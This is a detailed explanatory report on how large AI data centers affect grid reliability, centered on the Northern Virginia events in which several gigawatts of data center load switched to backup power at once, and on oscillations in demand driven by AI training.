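# AI Data Centers and the Power Grid: Reliability, Curtailment and Emergency Response

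## How a grid stays in balance, and how a data center draws power

A data center is a building or campus that houses servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Before the AI boom, a data center typically drew less than 100 megawatts (MW), according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), and grid planners could treat it as a large but predictable customer. The largest AI sites now draw around ten times as much. Automatic protection can disconnect such a site from the grid in a fraction of a second, the computation inside can make its demand rise and fall rhythmically, and software can lower that demand on request. The effect on other customers depends on how the grid balances supply and demand.

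### Size and growth

The largest AI site running in November 2026 was the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. Epoch AI counts only the power the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling, and estimates it from satellite images, permits and chip counts. About 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. The trend is clearer than any single estimate, with the record for one site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft's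 Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

One gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) is still small compared with the demand on a regional grid. Based on the peaks that Bashir and colleagues list, it is about 0.6 percent of the highest hourly demand in PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and 1.2 percent in ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. But data centers are often built near one another. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists 11,300 MW of data centers in operation and 37,500 MW planned in Virginia alone. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that in at least four states, the very large "hyperscale" facilities use 10 percent or more of all electricity sold.

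US data centers used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023. Bashir and colleagues cite a projection of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028, or up to 12 percent of national consumption. Data centers made up half of all growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) text in *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that total US consumption will rise by close to 2 percent in 2026, led by data centers, air conditioning and industry.

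Planners build the grid to meet the hour of highest demand, so they care more about that peak than about the annual total. In 2022, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 55 GW over ten years. Later editions raised that forecast to 80 GW, then 132 GW, and then 224 GW in the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. Growth of 224 GW would put the peak 24 percent above that of 2025, and Utility Dive reports that new data centers account for most of the increase. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW, a fifth of US power, within seven months. Forecasts that change this quickly deserve some distrust, and Song and colleagues note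 that developers file some of their connection requests speculatively, so nobody has a firm count of future demand.

### Frequency, voltage and reserves

Transmission lines store almost no energy, so generators must at every moment produce what customers consume plus what the wires lose. Any mismatch immediately changes the generators' speed. North America has four separate grids, or interconnections: Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec. The conventional generators in each grid rotate in step, so NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares each interconnection to a single large machine. The speed of that machine is the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second (60 Hz).

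When a large block of demand suddenly disappears, power plants at first keep putting in as much mechanical energy as before. The surplus speeds up their rotors, and frequency rises above 60 Hz. A sudden increase in demand, or the loss of a power plant, slows the rotors and lowers the frequency. If nothing stopped the fall, it could cause cascading outages or the collapse of the whole interconnection.

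Inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning rotors, is the first thing to slow a change in grid frequency. When supply falls short, the rotors release energy into the grid, so frequency falls more slowly. When demand disappears, they absorb the excess. Solar farms and batteries connect through electronics and have no spinning mass, although their controls can partly imitate its effect.

Governors act next. A governor works like a car's cruise control, sensing the local frequency and adjusting the energy going into the generator. A governor with a typical "droop" setting of 5 percent would change output by the generator's full capacity for a frequency error of 3 Hz, and by a tenth of that for an error of 0.3 Hz. Governors stop the frequency from drifting further but do not return it to 60 Hz.

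Operating reserves do that last job. They are generation (and sometimes interruptible demand) that the grid operator keeps ready beyond what it needs at the moment. Some of the generators are already spinning in step with the grid, and others need minutes to start. Software sends the plants new output targets every few seconds, and dispatchers make further changes by hand.

To know how much to correct, the operator of each area watches its area control error (ACE), a running measure in megawatts of how far the area is from meeting its own obligations. Leaving out small corrections for meter and clock errors, NERC defines it as

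ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz, sets the area's share of the work of holding frequency steady. Take an area with B = −50 that has arranged to import 300 MW but is importing 310, while frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. Its ACE is −10 + 5 = −5, so it should generate 5 MW more. If 1,500 MW of demand drops out of an area, the unused power spills over to its neighbors, ACE jumps by roughly that amount, and dispatchers have to turn plants down. NERC's standards allow 30 minutes to bring a large excursion back within limits, according to PJM.

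The balancing machinery can respond to a sudden loss of either generation or demand, but engineers built it mainly for lost generation. Generators fail somewhere every day, and grids carry reserves against the loss of a large one. Planners did not prepare for the simultaneous loss of very large amounts of demand, as NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* acknowledges, because until recently no group of customers could cause such a loss.

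Voltage is local, whereas frequency is essentially the same across a whole interconnection. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a loss of demand in Northern Virginia that caused a frequency spike across the Eastern grid. Voltage drops as current flows through lines and transformers, and heavier current causes a larger drop. Utilities therefore support the voltage near big loads, often with banks of capacitors. When a big load disconnects, the current falls and less voltage is lost along the line, but the capacitors keep raising the voltage. It overshoots until operators or automatic controls switch some of that support out. The overshoot can drive more data centers onto backup power, which removes still more load, as happened in Northern Virginia in July 2026.

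Grid operators have managed for a century without knowing what individual customers are doing because customers' demand peaks at different times, which engineers call load diversity. During a heat wave, air-conditioning demand rises across a city, but the total stays smooth because compressors cycle on and off at different moments. On residential lines, customers' individual peaks add up to between 1.4 and 3 times the actual combined peak. Bashir and colleagues argue that AI training lacks this diversity because tens of thousands of processors work on one job in lockstep and pause together. Protective equipment also acts in unison if many sites use the same settings.

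### From the transmission line to the chip

A large campus takes its power from the transmission network at a substation, where transformers step the voltage down. Cables then carry the power to the computing halls, losing 2 to 3 percent along the way, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). It next passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), battery-backed equipment that keeps the servers running when grid voltage leaves its acceptable range and loses another 2 to 4 percent. Power supplies in the racks convert alternating to direct current (4 to 6 percent lost), and regulators on the circuit boards lower the voltage to below one volt for the processors (8 to 12 percent lost). After these losses, about 77 to 85 percent of the electricity on this path reaches the chips.

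Currents get very large toward the end of that chain. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. A future one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes at the usual 48 volts, so Song and colleagues expect designers to move to 800 volts.

Cooling and other overheads add to the computing load. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, the energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a ratio of 1.1 to 1.2, which Mughees and colleagues assume, overheads take 9 to 17 percent of the total. Overheads can be much larger at sites that rent space to many tenants, where computing accounts for only 56 percent of consumption in an IEA breakdown that Song and colleagues use. Cooling also affects reliability, because chillers and pumps are sensitive to voltage too, and servers cannot run long without them.

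### What takes a data center off the grid

When lightning or a broken part causes a fault (a short circuit or similar failure) on a transmission line, voltage in the surrounding area drops sharply until automatic switches isolate the line. In a July 2024 incident in Northern Virginia, the faults lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds. Staying connected through such a dip is called ride-through. The data center's own equipment, mostly the UPS and its control settings, determines whether it rides through or transfers its load to its batteries and generators, without any action by the utility.

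Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) designs differ in how they affect the grid. NERC describes central battery units of 2 to 5 MW each and small units of 3 to 4 kW in individual racks. Both kinds pick up the load the instant voltage dips and return it to the grid soon after voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only briefly. The batteries can carry the load for a short time, long enough to start a backup generator if the power stays out. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel instead of batteries and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. After a rotary UPS takes over the load, staff typically have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

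Many sites also count voltage dips. If a set number occur within a set time, typically three within a minute, the whole site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it manually. Sites do this because, from their side, repeated dips suggest that worse is coming. But utilities commonly program a line to re-energize itself several times after a fault, in case the cause has cleared. Each failed attempt produces another dip, so a single fault can trigger the switch to backup power.

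Data centers tend to be set to switch from the grid to batteries early in a voltage dip because, as Power Magazine puts it, "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." This was harmless while the industry was small. Companies then copied the same reference designs from campus to campus, so many data centers now react to the same dip in the same way.

### Three timescales

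Ride-through and power oscillations happen within milliseconds to seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, so the outcome depends on settings that engineers chose beforehand. On the grid's side, only inertia (which NERC assigns to the first 12 seconds), governors and other automatic controls act quickly enough to affect the outcome.

Over minutes to hours, dispatchers call up reserves, and customers who have signed up for demand response reduce their consumption in return for payment. A data center can contribute by running its generators, discharging batteries, or using workload control, software that pauses, slows or moves computing jobs.

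A data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while connecting it to the grid and building the power plants and lines to serve it takes 5 to 10 years, according to Song and colleagues. Some gigawatt sites are built faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. Much of the argument over who may connect, and on what terms, comes from this difference in timing.

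### Who is in charge in the United States

The local utility, such as Dominion Energy in Northern Virginia, owns the wires, connects the customer and sends the bill. A grid operator such as PJM or ERCOT balances supply and demand across many utilities and runs the wholesale market, but generally owns no lines. States are responsible for local distribution, and their commissions set retail rates and the terms of utility service.

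The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. It also designated NERC, a not-for-profit body, to oversee the reliability of the high-voltage grid. ReliabilityFirst's *Pennsylvania Resource Adequacy Testimony* (2026) explains that NERC drafts the standards, FERC approves them or sends them back, and six regional organizations, including ReliabilityFirst, help enforce them. The standards bind only the kinds of organization that NERC registers, and in August 2026 data centers were not among them, PJM noted. The Department of Energy sets no routine rules for the grid, but federal law lets it order power plants to run in an emergency. In Texas, the state's utility commission, not FERC, oversees the ERCOT market, though NERC's standards still apply.

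When supply runs short, a grid operator declares an energy emergency alert at one of three levels. Entergy's *MISO Operating Procedures* (2022) sets out how MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, applies them. At level 1, every available plant is in use or starting up, and the reserves are intact. At level 2, the operator draws on those reserves, calls on demand response, buys emergency power, asks the public to use less and prepares to cut customers off. At level 3, the operator is ordering, or is about to order, utilities to disconnect customers who have paid for uninterrupted service, usually one district after another for a limited time. The scale covers only shortages, so it has no level for the excess power left when a cluster of data centers drops off the grid.

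## Northern Virginia: data centers leave the grid together

PJM had that kind of excess on the morning of July 22, 2026. A 230-kilovolt (kV) line failed in Northern Virginia, and within two minutes data centers drawing about 3,800 MW had moved to their own batteries and generators. It was the largest load transfer PJM had experienced. Two earlier transfers, also in Dominion Energy's territory, on July 10, 2024 and February 17, 2025, involved about 1,500 MW each.

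Most of the public evidence on the July 2026 event comes from a meeting of PJM's Operating Committee two weeks later. Wharton (2026) presented PJM's measurements in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and Dominion added a second-by-second timeline that it labeled preliminary.

### July 22, 2026

The data centers Dominion serves cluster in two areas outside Washington, which the utility calls load pockets. The Loudoun County pocket draws up to 4,248 MW and the Prince William County pocket up to 2,186 MW, though the two peaks may not coincide.

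The line that failed carries each phase of its current on a pair of wires. Near the Roundtable substation, one wire pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it to a tower. The sleeve had overheated, apparently because the bolts on a connection there had the wrong torque. Dominion inspected the line's other bolts and X-rayed the other sleeves without reporting further problems. It planned to finish a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026 but does not appear to have published one.

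The failure caused a short circuit between two phases, with a current of 28,800 amperes. Breakers at both ends disconnected the line within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. That is how the protection should work, and Wharton reported no stuck breakers or malfunctioning relays.

The breakers then reclosed repeatedly to restore the line, but the fault was still there, and each attempt caused another voltage dip in the area. The first attempt came immediately, at 07:56:09. The breaker at the Roundtable end reclosed again at 07:56:25, and the one at the far end, at the Enterprise substation, at 07:56:30. Both reclosed a last time about a minute later, after which the line stayed out of service. Dominion found that one data center had fed current back into the fault during three of the attempts.

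Dominion timed the first loss of load, 2,970 MW, at 07:56:33. Voltage then rose. A UPS has an upper voltage limit as well as a lower one, and according to PJM, the high voltage drove more data centers onto backup power. Dominion timed this second loss, 1,099 MW, at 07:57:40.

High voltage may not explain the whole second wave. The breakers re-energized the broken line at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, so the remaining data centers went through two more voltage dips in the 15 seconds before they left the grid. Neither PJM nor Dominion has published the site-level records that would separate the two causes.

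Bringing the voltage down took a few minutes. A capacitor bank at Ashburn switched out at the same time as the second loss, and two more, at Dranesville and Clifton, followed by 07:58:14. Two reactors, coils that lower voltage, switched in at 07:59:05 and 07:59:55. Dominion credits automatic overvoltage protection and its operators. Voltage controls on nearby power plants also helped.

Meanwhile, PJM had too much generation. Its area control error went from −246 MW at 7:55:45 to +3,928 MW at 7:56:45. Much of the unused power flowed to neighboring grids, and PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in half a minute. Dispatchers ordered plants to reduce output and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes. The standard allows 30 minutes.

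The data centers' owners returned the load to the grid within 30 minutes. That return is a second disturbance for dispatchers, who have just reduced power plants' output. The returning load can also be larger than the load that was lost, because sites recharge their batteries as they reconnect, according to *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (Smolaks, 2026), an analysis from the data center advisory body Uptime Institute.

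### How much load left

PJM and Dominion both round the loss to 3,800 MW, but the underlying figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across all of PJM, from 99,984 MW at 7:55:40 to 96,205 MW at 7:56:45 |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 MW at 07:56 to 13,579 MW at 07:57 |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two losses in Dominion's timeline (2,970 + 1,099) |

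The first two are net changes, so they include changes in other customers' demand during the same minute. The timing does not match either. Demand across PJM reached its low at 7:56:45, but by Dominion's timeline only the first loss, of 2,970 MW, had occurred by then, and the second came 55 seconds later. Neither organization has explained the discrepancy.

Dominion's zone lost more than a fifth of its demand by any of these figures. PJM as a whole lost 3.8 percent.

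### What the frequency rise implies for a larger loss

Frequency across the Eastern Interconnection peaked at 60.092 Hz. Dividing the megawatts of demand lost by the rise in frequency gives a rough measure of the grid's stiffness, which is how much demand must drop to raise the frequency by a given amount.

The calculation needs a starting frequency, and PJM labels only the peak on its chart. Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million power-quality sensors, measured a frequency close to 60 Hz just before the event. Taking exactly 60 Hz and PJM's own total:

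3,779 MW ÷ 0.092 Hz ≈ 41,000 MW per Hz, or about 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz

Using the sum of the two waves instead gives 4,400 MW per 0.1 Hz. The starting frequency affects the estimate more. If it had been anywhere within 0.02 Hz of 60 Hz, PJM's total would give between 3,400 and 5,200 MW per 0.1 Hz.

The July 2024 event can be used to check this estimate. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz after the loss of about 1,500 MW of load. That works out to 3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz if frequency started at 60 Hz, or about 4,050 MW if it started at 60.01 Hz. The two events are therefore compatible, but they do not determine the figure precisely.

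*A New Threat to Power Grids*, a Wall Street Journal article by Blunt and Hiller (2026), reports that PJM's Mike Bryson asked in March 2026 what losing 3,000 or 5,000 MW of load would do. Losing 5,000 MW would raise the frequency to about 60.12 Hz at the grid's July 2026 stiffness, or 60.16 Hz at its 2024 stiffness. If both of Dominion's pockets disconnected at their combined maximum load of 6,434 MW, the frequency would rise to between 60.16 and 60.20 Hz.

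These excursions are small. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposes that data centers should run normally at any frequency up to 61.2 Hz. On a straight-line estimate, reaching that frequency would take a loss of about 49,000 MW of load, half of what PJM was serving that morning.

A straight-line estimate is unreliable that far out because it assumes that generators respond to each additional megawatt as they did to the first, and a plant already running at its minimum output cannot go lower. The grid also resists disturbances less when fewer generators are running, so a ratio measured on a summer weekday morning may be too optimistic for a mild night. Smaller grids can tolerate much less. ERCOT puts its danger point at a sudden loss of about 2,600 MW, according to Blunt and Hiller.

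The estimate also assumes a fixed loss, but on July 22 the loss grew during the event. Losing the first 2,970 MW would have raised frequency by only about 0.07 Hz, but according to PJM, the accompanying voltage rise caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. For a cluster like Northern Virginia's, local voltage therefore looks like a more immediate danger than frequency.

### July 10, 2024: three dips and out

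NERC's investigation of the 2024 event is more detailed than any yet published for 2026. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges, failed on a 230 kV line. The breakers tried to restore the line in three rounds, and the surrounding area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. During the dips, voltage fell to 25–40 percent of normal.

About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared. NERC established that all of it came from data centers and that no utility equipment had disconnected it. In the presentation *Data Center Event*, NERC engineer Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate load points at 25 to 30 substations. Individual load points lost between 2 and 85 MW.

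Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds in, and that load stayed off the grid for hours. Investigators learned from the owners that many sites counted dips and had locked themselves onto backup power at the third. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold for a counted dip at roughly 70 to 80 percent of normal voltage. All six dips fell far below that.

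The breakers' schedule in July 2026 was almost identical. The table gives seconds from the initial fault, calculated from NERC's and Dominion's timestamps.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate attempt to restore the line | 0.5 | under 1 |
| Second round, first end | 15.9 | 16 |
| Second round, other end | 21.3 | 21 |
| Third round, first end | 76.2 | 76 |
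| Third round, other end | 81.7 | 81 |
| Main loss of load | 15.9 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
| Second loss of load | none reported | 91 (1,099 MW) |

In 2026 the main loss again came after the third dip and well within a minute, as the counting scheme would produce. This evidence is circumstantial. Wharton says only that the transfer was "likely due to voltage ride-through performance", and the loss was recorded eight seconds after the third dip, so it may have had other causes. The load also came back much faster than in 2024, perhaps because fewer sites locked themselves out or because their staff had learned to reconnect quickly.

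The consequences in 2024 were mild. Frequency settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107 percent of normal, which NERC did not consider a reliability risk, and operators removed capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC was concerned about the effects of a bigger loss and about reconnection. It recommended that utilities' operating agreements limit how fast large loads may return, and that utilities consider voltage-sensitive customers when they program breakers to try re-energizing a line.

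### February 17, 2025

Much less is public about the second event. Blunt and Hiller report that a high-voltage line in Dominion's territory malfunctioned and roughly 40 data centers switched to backup power at once, compared with about 70 in the 2024 event. PJM puts both losses at about 1,500 MW. If those counts are right, the average load lost per site rose from about 21 MW to about 38 MW in seven months.

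PJM turned generation down quickly on both occasions. "It didn't cause an emergency, but I would say it caused concern," Bryson said.

### Why correct settings add up to a joint failure

In these events, each data center's equipment detected a voltage outside its limits and kept the servers running, as intended. The transfer to backup power appears as a success in each site's own records.

The limits come from the needs of the hardware. Bauer reported that when NERC asked the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, to explain the 2024 event, the coalition replied that its members design to the ITIC curve. The curve is an information-technology industry chart of how deep a voltage dip, or how high a surge, computer equipment should tolerate and for how long. The coalition added that cooling is critical after a disturbance and that sites use more than one power design. Talukdar and colleagues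 point out that the Virginia sites stayed within the curve in 2024, and that the curve exists to protect individual servers, not to keep a regional grid stable.

Utilities solve a similar problem on their own lines by staggering their breakers. Those closest to a fault act first and those further away wait, so only the faulted part of the network loses power. This worked on July 22, and Dominion lost one line. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity in Power Magazine, argues that data centers have no equivalent, because their thousands of devices all act at once and have no plan for reconnecting. Savalia blames the lack of coordination among sites and with the utility's schedule for retrying a line, rather than any individual setting.

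Individual owners also have little reason to act alone. The largest load point in the 2024 event lost 85 MW, which is very little on a grid the size of PJM, so a single site that stays connected barely helps the grid and puts its own equipment at greater risk. Retrofits can also be expensive. Savalia concedes that some sites need only new settings, while others need changes to firmware that vendors never designed to be adjustable, or a redesign that takes years. Savalia also thinks part of the existing fleet cannot ride through a disturbance at all. Cooling is a particular weak point, because many sites put only their computing equipment behind the UPS. Smolaks describes proposals to install larger UPS systems that would cover the whole building.

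A laboratory test suggests that newer designs could avoid the lockout. Talukdar and colleagues connected a real controller to a simulated data center and grid, then replayed the 2024 dips. The controller judged each dip by its depth, duration and speed of voltage recovery instead of counting dips, while a large battery supplied power. The simulated site's demand returned to its earlier level within 100 milliseconds of voltage returning to normal. Four of the seven researchers work for Verrus, which developed the design. The test covered one site, so it does not show how a cluster of mixed equipment would behave.

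Utilities can also help. Savalia asks them to publish their schedules for retrying lines, since data center engineers cannot coordinate with a sequence they have never seen. In the *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025), staff at the Virginia State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, recommended that utilities review those schedules for lines serving large loads and work with existing customers to loosen their trip settings. They also suggested using electronic voltage controls, which respond faster than switched capacitor banks. On July 22, the next capacitor bank in Dominion's timeline switched out 67 seconds after the first loss, and by then the second group of data centers was leaving the grid.

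Dominion had already begun working with its customers on their settings. The same staff report, from November 2025, found that this had "shown promise in limiting grid disturbances". The largest transfer yet happened eight months later, so the work had not fixed the problem. It may still have helped, as nobody has estimated how much load would have left the grid without it.

Dominion's connection requirements now address the 2024 pattern almost exactly. Large customers must show they can ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, according to Egan and Choi, who propose ride-through limits for all of PJM. NERC has issued alerts on the problem, but no federal standard yet requires data centers to stay connected.

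### Near miss or successful recovery

PJM says the data centers should have stayed connected. "We feel they are disconnecting too early," Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the Operating Committee, said of the July 2026 event, according to PJM. Bernabeu compared the problem to one that grid operators had with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also came with settings that disconnected them during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those generators in 2019.

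PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. According to an opinion article by the energy analyst Brandon Owens, Dominion said its operators returned the system to normal within minutes. Ting Labs, whose sensors picked up the frequency change across the Eastern Interconnection, found that the sharpest effects lasted about two minutes and that full recovery took close to ten. It concluded that the grid had worked. Smolaks, however, called the event a near miss because grids usually clear such a fault in milliseconds.

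The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The frequency figures support the operators because the Eastern Interconnection was nowhere near its limits and PJM recovered in less than a third of the time it had. But these figures describe how the grid copes with a loss of a given size, and the size depended on settings inside customers' buildings that PJM and Dominion did not control and, judging by PJM's surprise, did not fully know about. The loss was also about two and a half times as large as in either earlier event.

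Dominion had over 48 GW of data center load under contract in December 2025 and added more than 5 GW in the following months, according to Oladimeji (2026) in the trade publication Baxtel. Much of that will take years to build, if it is built at all. If new sites use the old settings, the next line failure in Loudoun County could cause more than 3,800 MW of load to disconnect.

The data center owners do not appear to have given a public account of July 2026 comparable to the coalition's explanation in 2024. Savalia's article comes closest, but it is not a statement from any company.

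No one has published how much of the lost load was running AI. PJM and Dominion count data centers as a single category. Dominion says, without citing a source, that its two Northern Virginia pockets process 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. The area has long housed ordinary cloud computing and storage, so it would be wrong to describe the 3,800 MW as AI demand. The distinction matters little to this kind of failure, because a UPS responds to the voltage at its terminals regardless of what the servers it supplies are computing.

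## Power swings from AI training, and oscillations traced to data centers

The type of computing a data center does matters more while it stays connected to the grid than when it disconnects. A site that answers web or chatbot queries handles many unrelated requests, so its demand changes gradually over the day. A site training one large AI model can drop most of its computing load and pick it up again every few seconds for weeks. If these swings match one of the grid's natural frequencies, the grid can amplify them. Data centers and similar loads have already caused oscillations on the Dominion and Texas grids and in the Midwest, but investigators have not traced any of those to AI training.

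### Why thousands of processors pause together

Training adjusts a model's parameters over many short iterations. In each one, every graphics processing unit (GPU) in the job processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The GPUs then exchange and combine their results so every copy of the model stays identical. No GPU can start the next iteration until the exchange is finished. The slowest GPU therefore sets the pace for the whole run, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out.

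A GPU runs close to its rated maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to idle while it exchanges results with other GPUs, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Mughees and colleagues put the low point at 20 to 25 percent of full power. Because all the GPUs change phase at once, the swing grows in proportion to the size of the job.

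Other pauses are less regular. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and GPUs may sit idle while it does. When hardware fails, the remaining GPUs have to wait while the job recovers. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how demand can collapse at the end of a run and stay low if no other job is waiting. Demand rises just as steeply when a job starts. Nvidia notes that power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

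*Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports that the industry first noticed these swings in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came online, and that inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, does not produce similar patterns.

### What the measurements show

Choukse and colleagues published a power trace from a large training job on Nvidia H100 servers. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Very large jobs can take tens of seconds per cycle. The researchers also say that demand can swing by tens of megawatts within one data center, but they cite a supplier's case study of xAI's Colossus cluster for that figure.

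The frequency of the power swings depends on the size of the model, the amount of data per iteration and the hardware, so it changes from one training run to the next. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* treats it as fixed within a run. A faster ripple also occurs on top of the main cycle. Mughees and colleagues estimate that some communication steps repeat every 25 to 50 milliseconds, which would put the ripple at 20 to 40 Hz.

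The most detailed public measurement from the grid's side comes from Dominion. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini et al., 2026) describes a 100 MW data center whose demand rose and fell by 10 to 15 MW every 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz) in July 2025. Operators noticed because a nearby line was out of service, which left one line to carry all the area's power, and the swings repeatedly set off that line's overload alarm. The operators suspected that the outage had made the grid unstable, but a full day of recordings showed that the data center had been cycling the same way before the outage.

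The researchers then checked the nearest power plant, a 700 MW station with four turbines, and found no effect on it. The swing had spread out over many lines and transformers before it got there.

Dominion's records for the site go back to June 2024. Its demand cycled at 0.7 Hz during the first summer, most often at 0.2 Hz after that, and at 0.4 Hz only about a year after it opened. Each pattern lasted for days or longer. A series of different training runs would look like this from outside, and all three frequencies are within the range that Choukse and colleagues measured. But the paper about the site does not identify what it was computing, so it may not have been AI training.

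### How a grid amplifies a rhythm

A grid has natural frequencies, as a bell does. Groups of generators at opposite ends of long transmission lines swing against each other at less than 1 Hz, and generators close together do so at roughly 1 to 2.5 Hz. The shaft of a large steam turbine can twist back and forth at 7 Hz to over 100 Hz. Engineers call each of these patterns a mode.

After a single disturbance, a mode swings and then dies away at a rate measured by the damping ratio, ζ (zeta). The ratio runs from 0, where the swing would never stop, to 1, where there would be no swing at all. A ratio of 0.05 (5 percent) or less is low for a large grid.

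A push that repeats produces a forced oscillation, which lasts as long as the pushing does. For a single mode, the gain is the size of this oscillation compared with the effect of the same push applied very slowly:

gain = 1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²]

Here r is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency of the mode. When the two are equal (r = 1), the gain is 1/(2ζ), so a mode with 5 percent damping amplifies the push tenfold and one with 10 percent damping amplifies it fivefold. If the frequency of the push is even 10 percent below or above the natural frequency, the gain of the 5 percent mode falls from 10 to less than 5.

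The oscillation builds up quickly compared with the length of a training run, which can last for months. A mode at 0.6 Hz with 5 percent damping reaches about two thirds of its final size in five seconds and nearly all of it in 20.

The gain multiplies the response of the mode, not the megawatts at the data center. That response also depends on location. A data center at a point on the grid that barely moves in a given mode will hardly excite it.

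For a worked example, take a site whose computers draw 400 MW while calculating and 100 MW while exchanging results, a swing of 300 MW. Suppose that it jumps instantly between the two levels and spends equal time at each, which makes its demand a square wave. Any such wave is the sum of smooth sine waves, one at the basic frequency (the fundamental) and others at multiples of it (the harmonics). Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the amplitude of harmonic number h as

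A = (4P / hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

where P is half the full swing and D is the duty cycle, the share of each cycle spent at high power. With P = 150 MW and D = 0.5, the fundamental (h = 1) is

4 × 150 / π ≈ 191 MW

This is more than 150 MW because a square wave spends all its time at its extremes, and so pushes harder than a sine wave with the same peaks. The duty cycle makes a large difference. Compute phases fill 55 to 80 percent of a typical training cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). The same 300 MW swing then gives:

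| Duty cycle | Fundamental | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 191 MW | 0 | 64 MW |
| 55% | 189 MW | 30 MW | 57 MW |
| 80% | 112 MW | 91 MW | 61 MW |

A training job whose power draw cycles at 0.2 Hz also pushes the grid at harmonics of 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, so it can excite the grid's natural oscillations at those higher frequencies.

### Oscillations that investigators traced to data centers

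Most of the documented oscillations had a different origin. Power electronics can start to oscillate on their own, without any rhythm in the computing. An electric heater draws less current when the voltage falls, which helps to calm a disturbance. A server's power supply keeps its power constant, so it draws more current when the voltage falls. For a small change in voltage Δv, Song and colleagues give the change in current as

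Δi = −(P/V²) Δv

where P is the power and V the normal voltage. The minus sign is why engineers call this negative resistance. When it outweighs the damping from the rest of the circuit, a small disturbance grows instead of dying out.

One night in June 2022, the voltage in a part of Dominion's territory with many data centers began to oscillate at 14.7 Hz, soon after a hydroelectric plant shut down its four generators. Staff at three substations noticed flickering. The oscillation lasted about two hours and stopped shortly after Dominion changed the setting of a nearby voltage-control device.

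*Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2025) uses grid recordings to trace the oscillations to a control mode in the data center, at 10 to 11 Hz, that lost its damping and became unstable as conditions on the local grid changed. The swings then appear to have grown until they hit the equipment's built-in limits and settled into a steady cycle at 14.7 Hz. The same thing had happened at other times, lasting from a few seconds to hours, often without any visible change on the grid. Dominion had no model of the equipment and had to ask the owner, who confirmed that the input stage of the UPS units was responsible.

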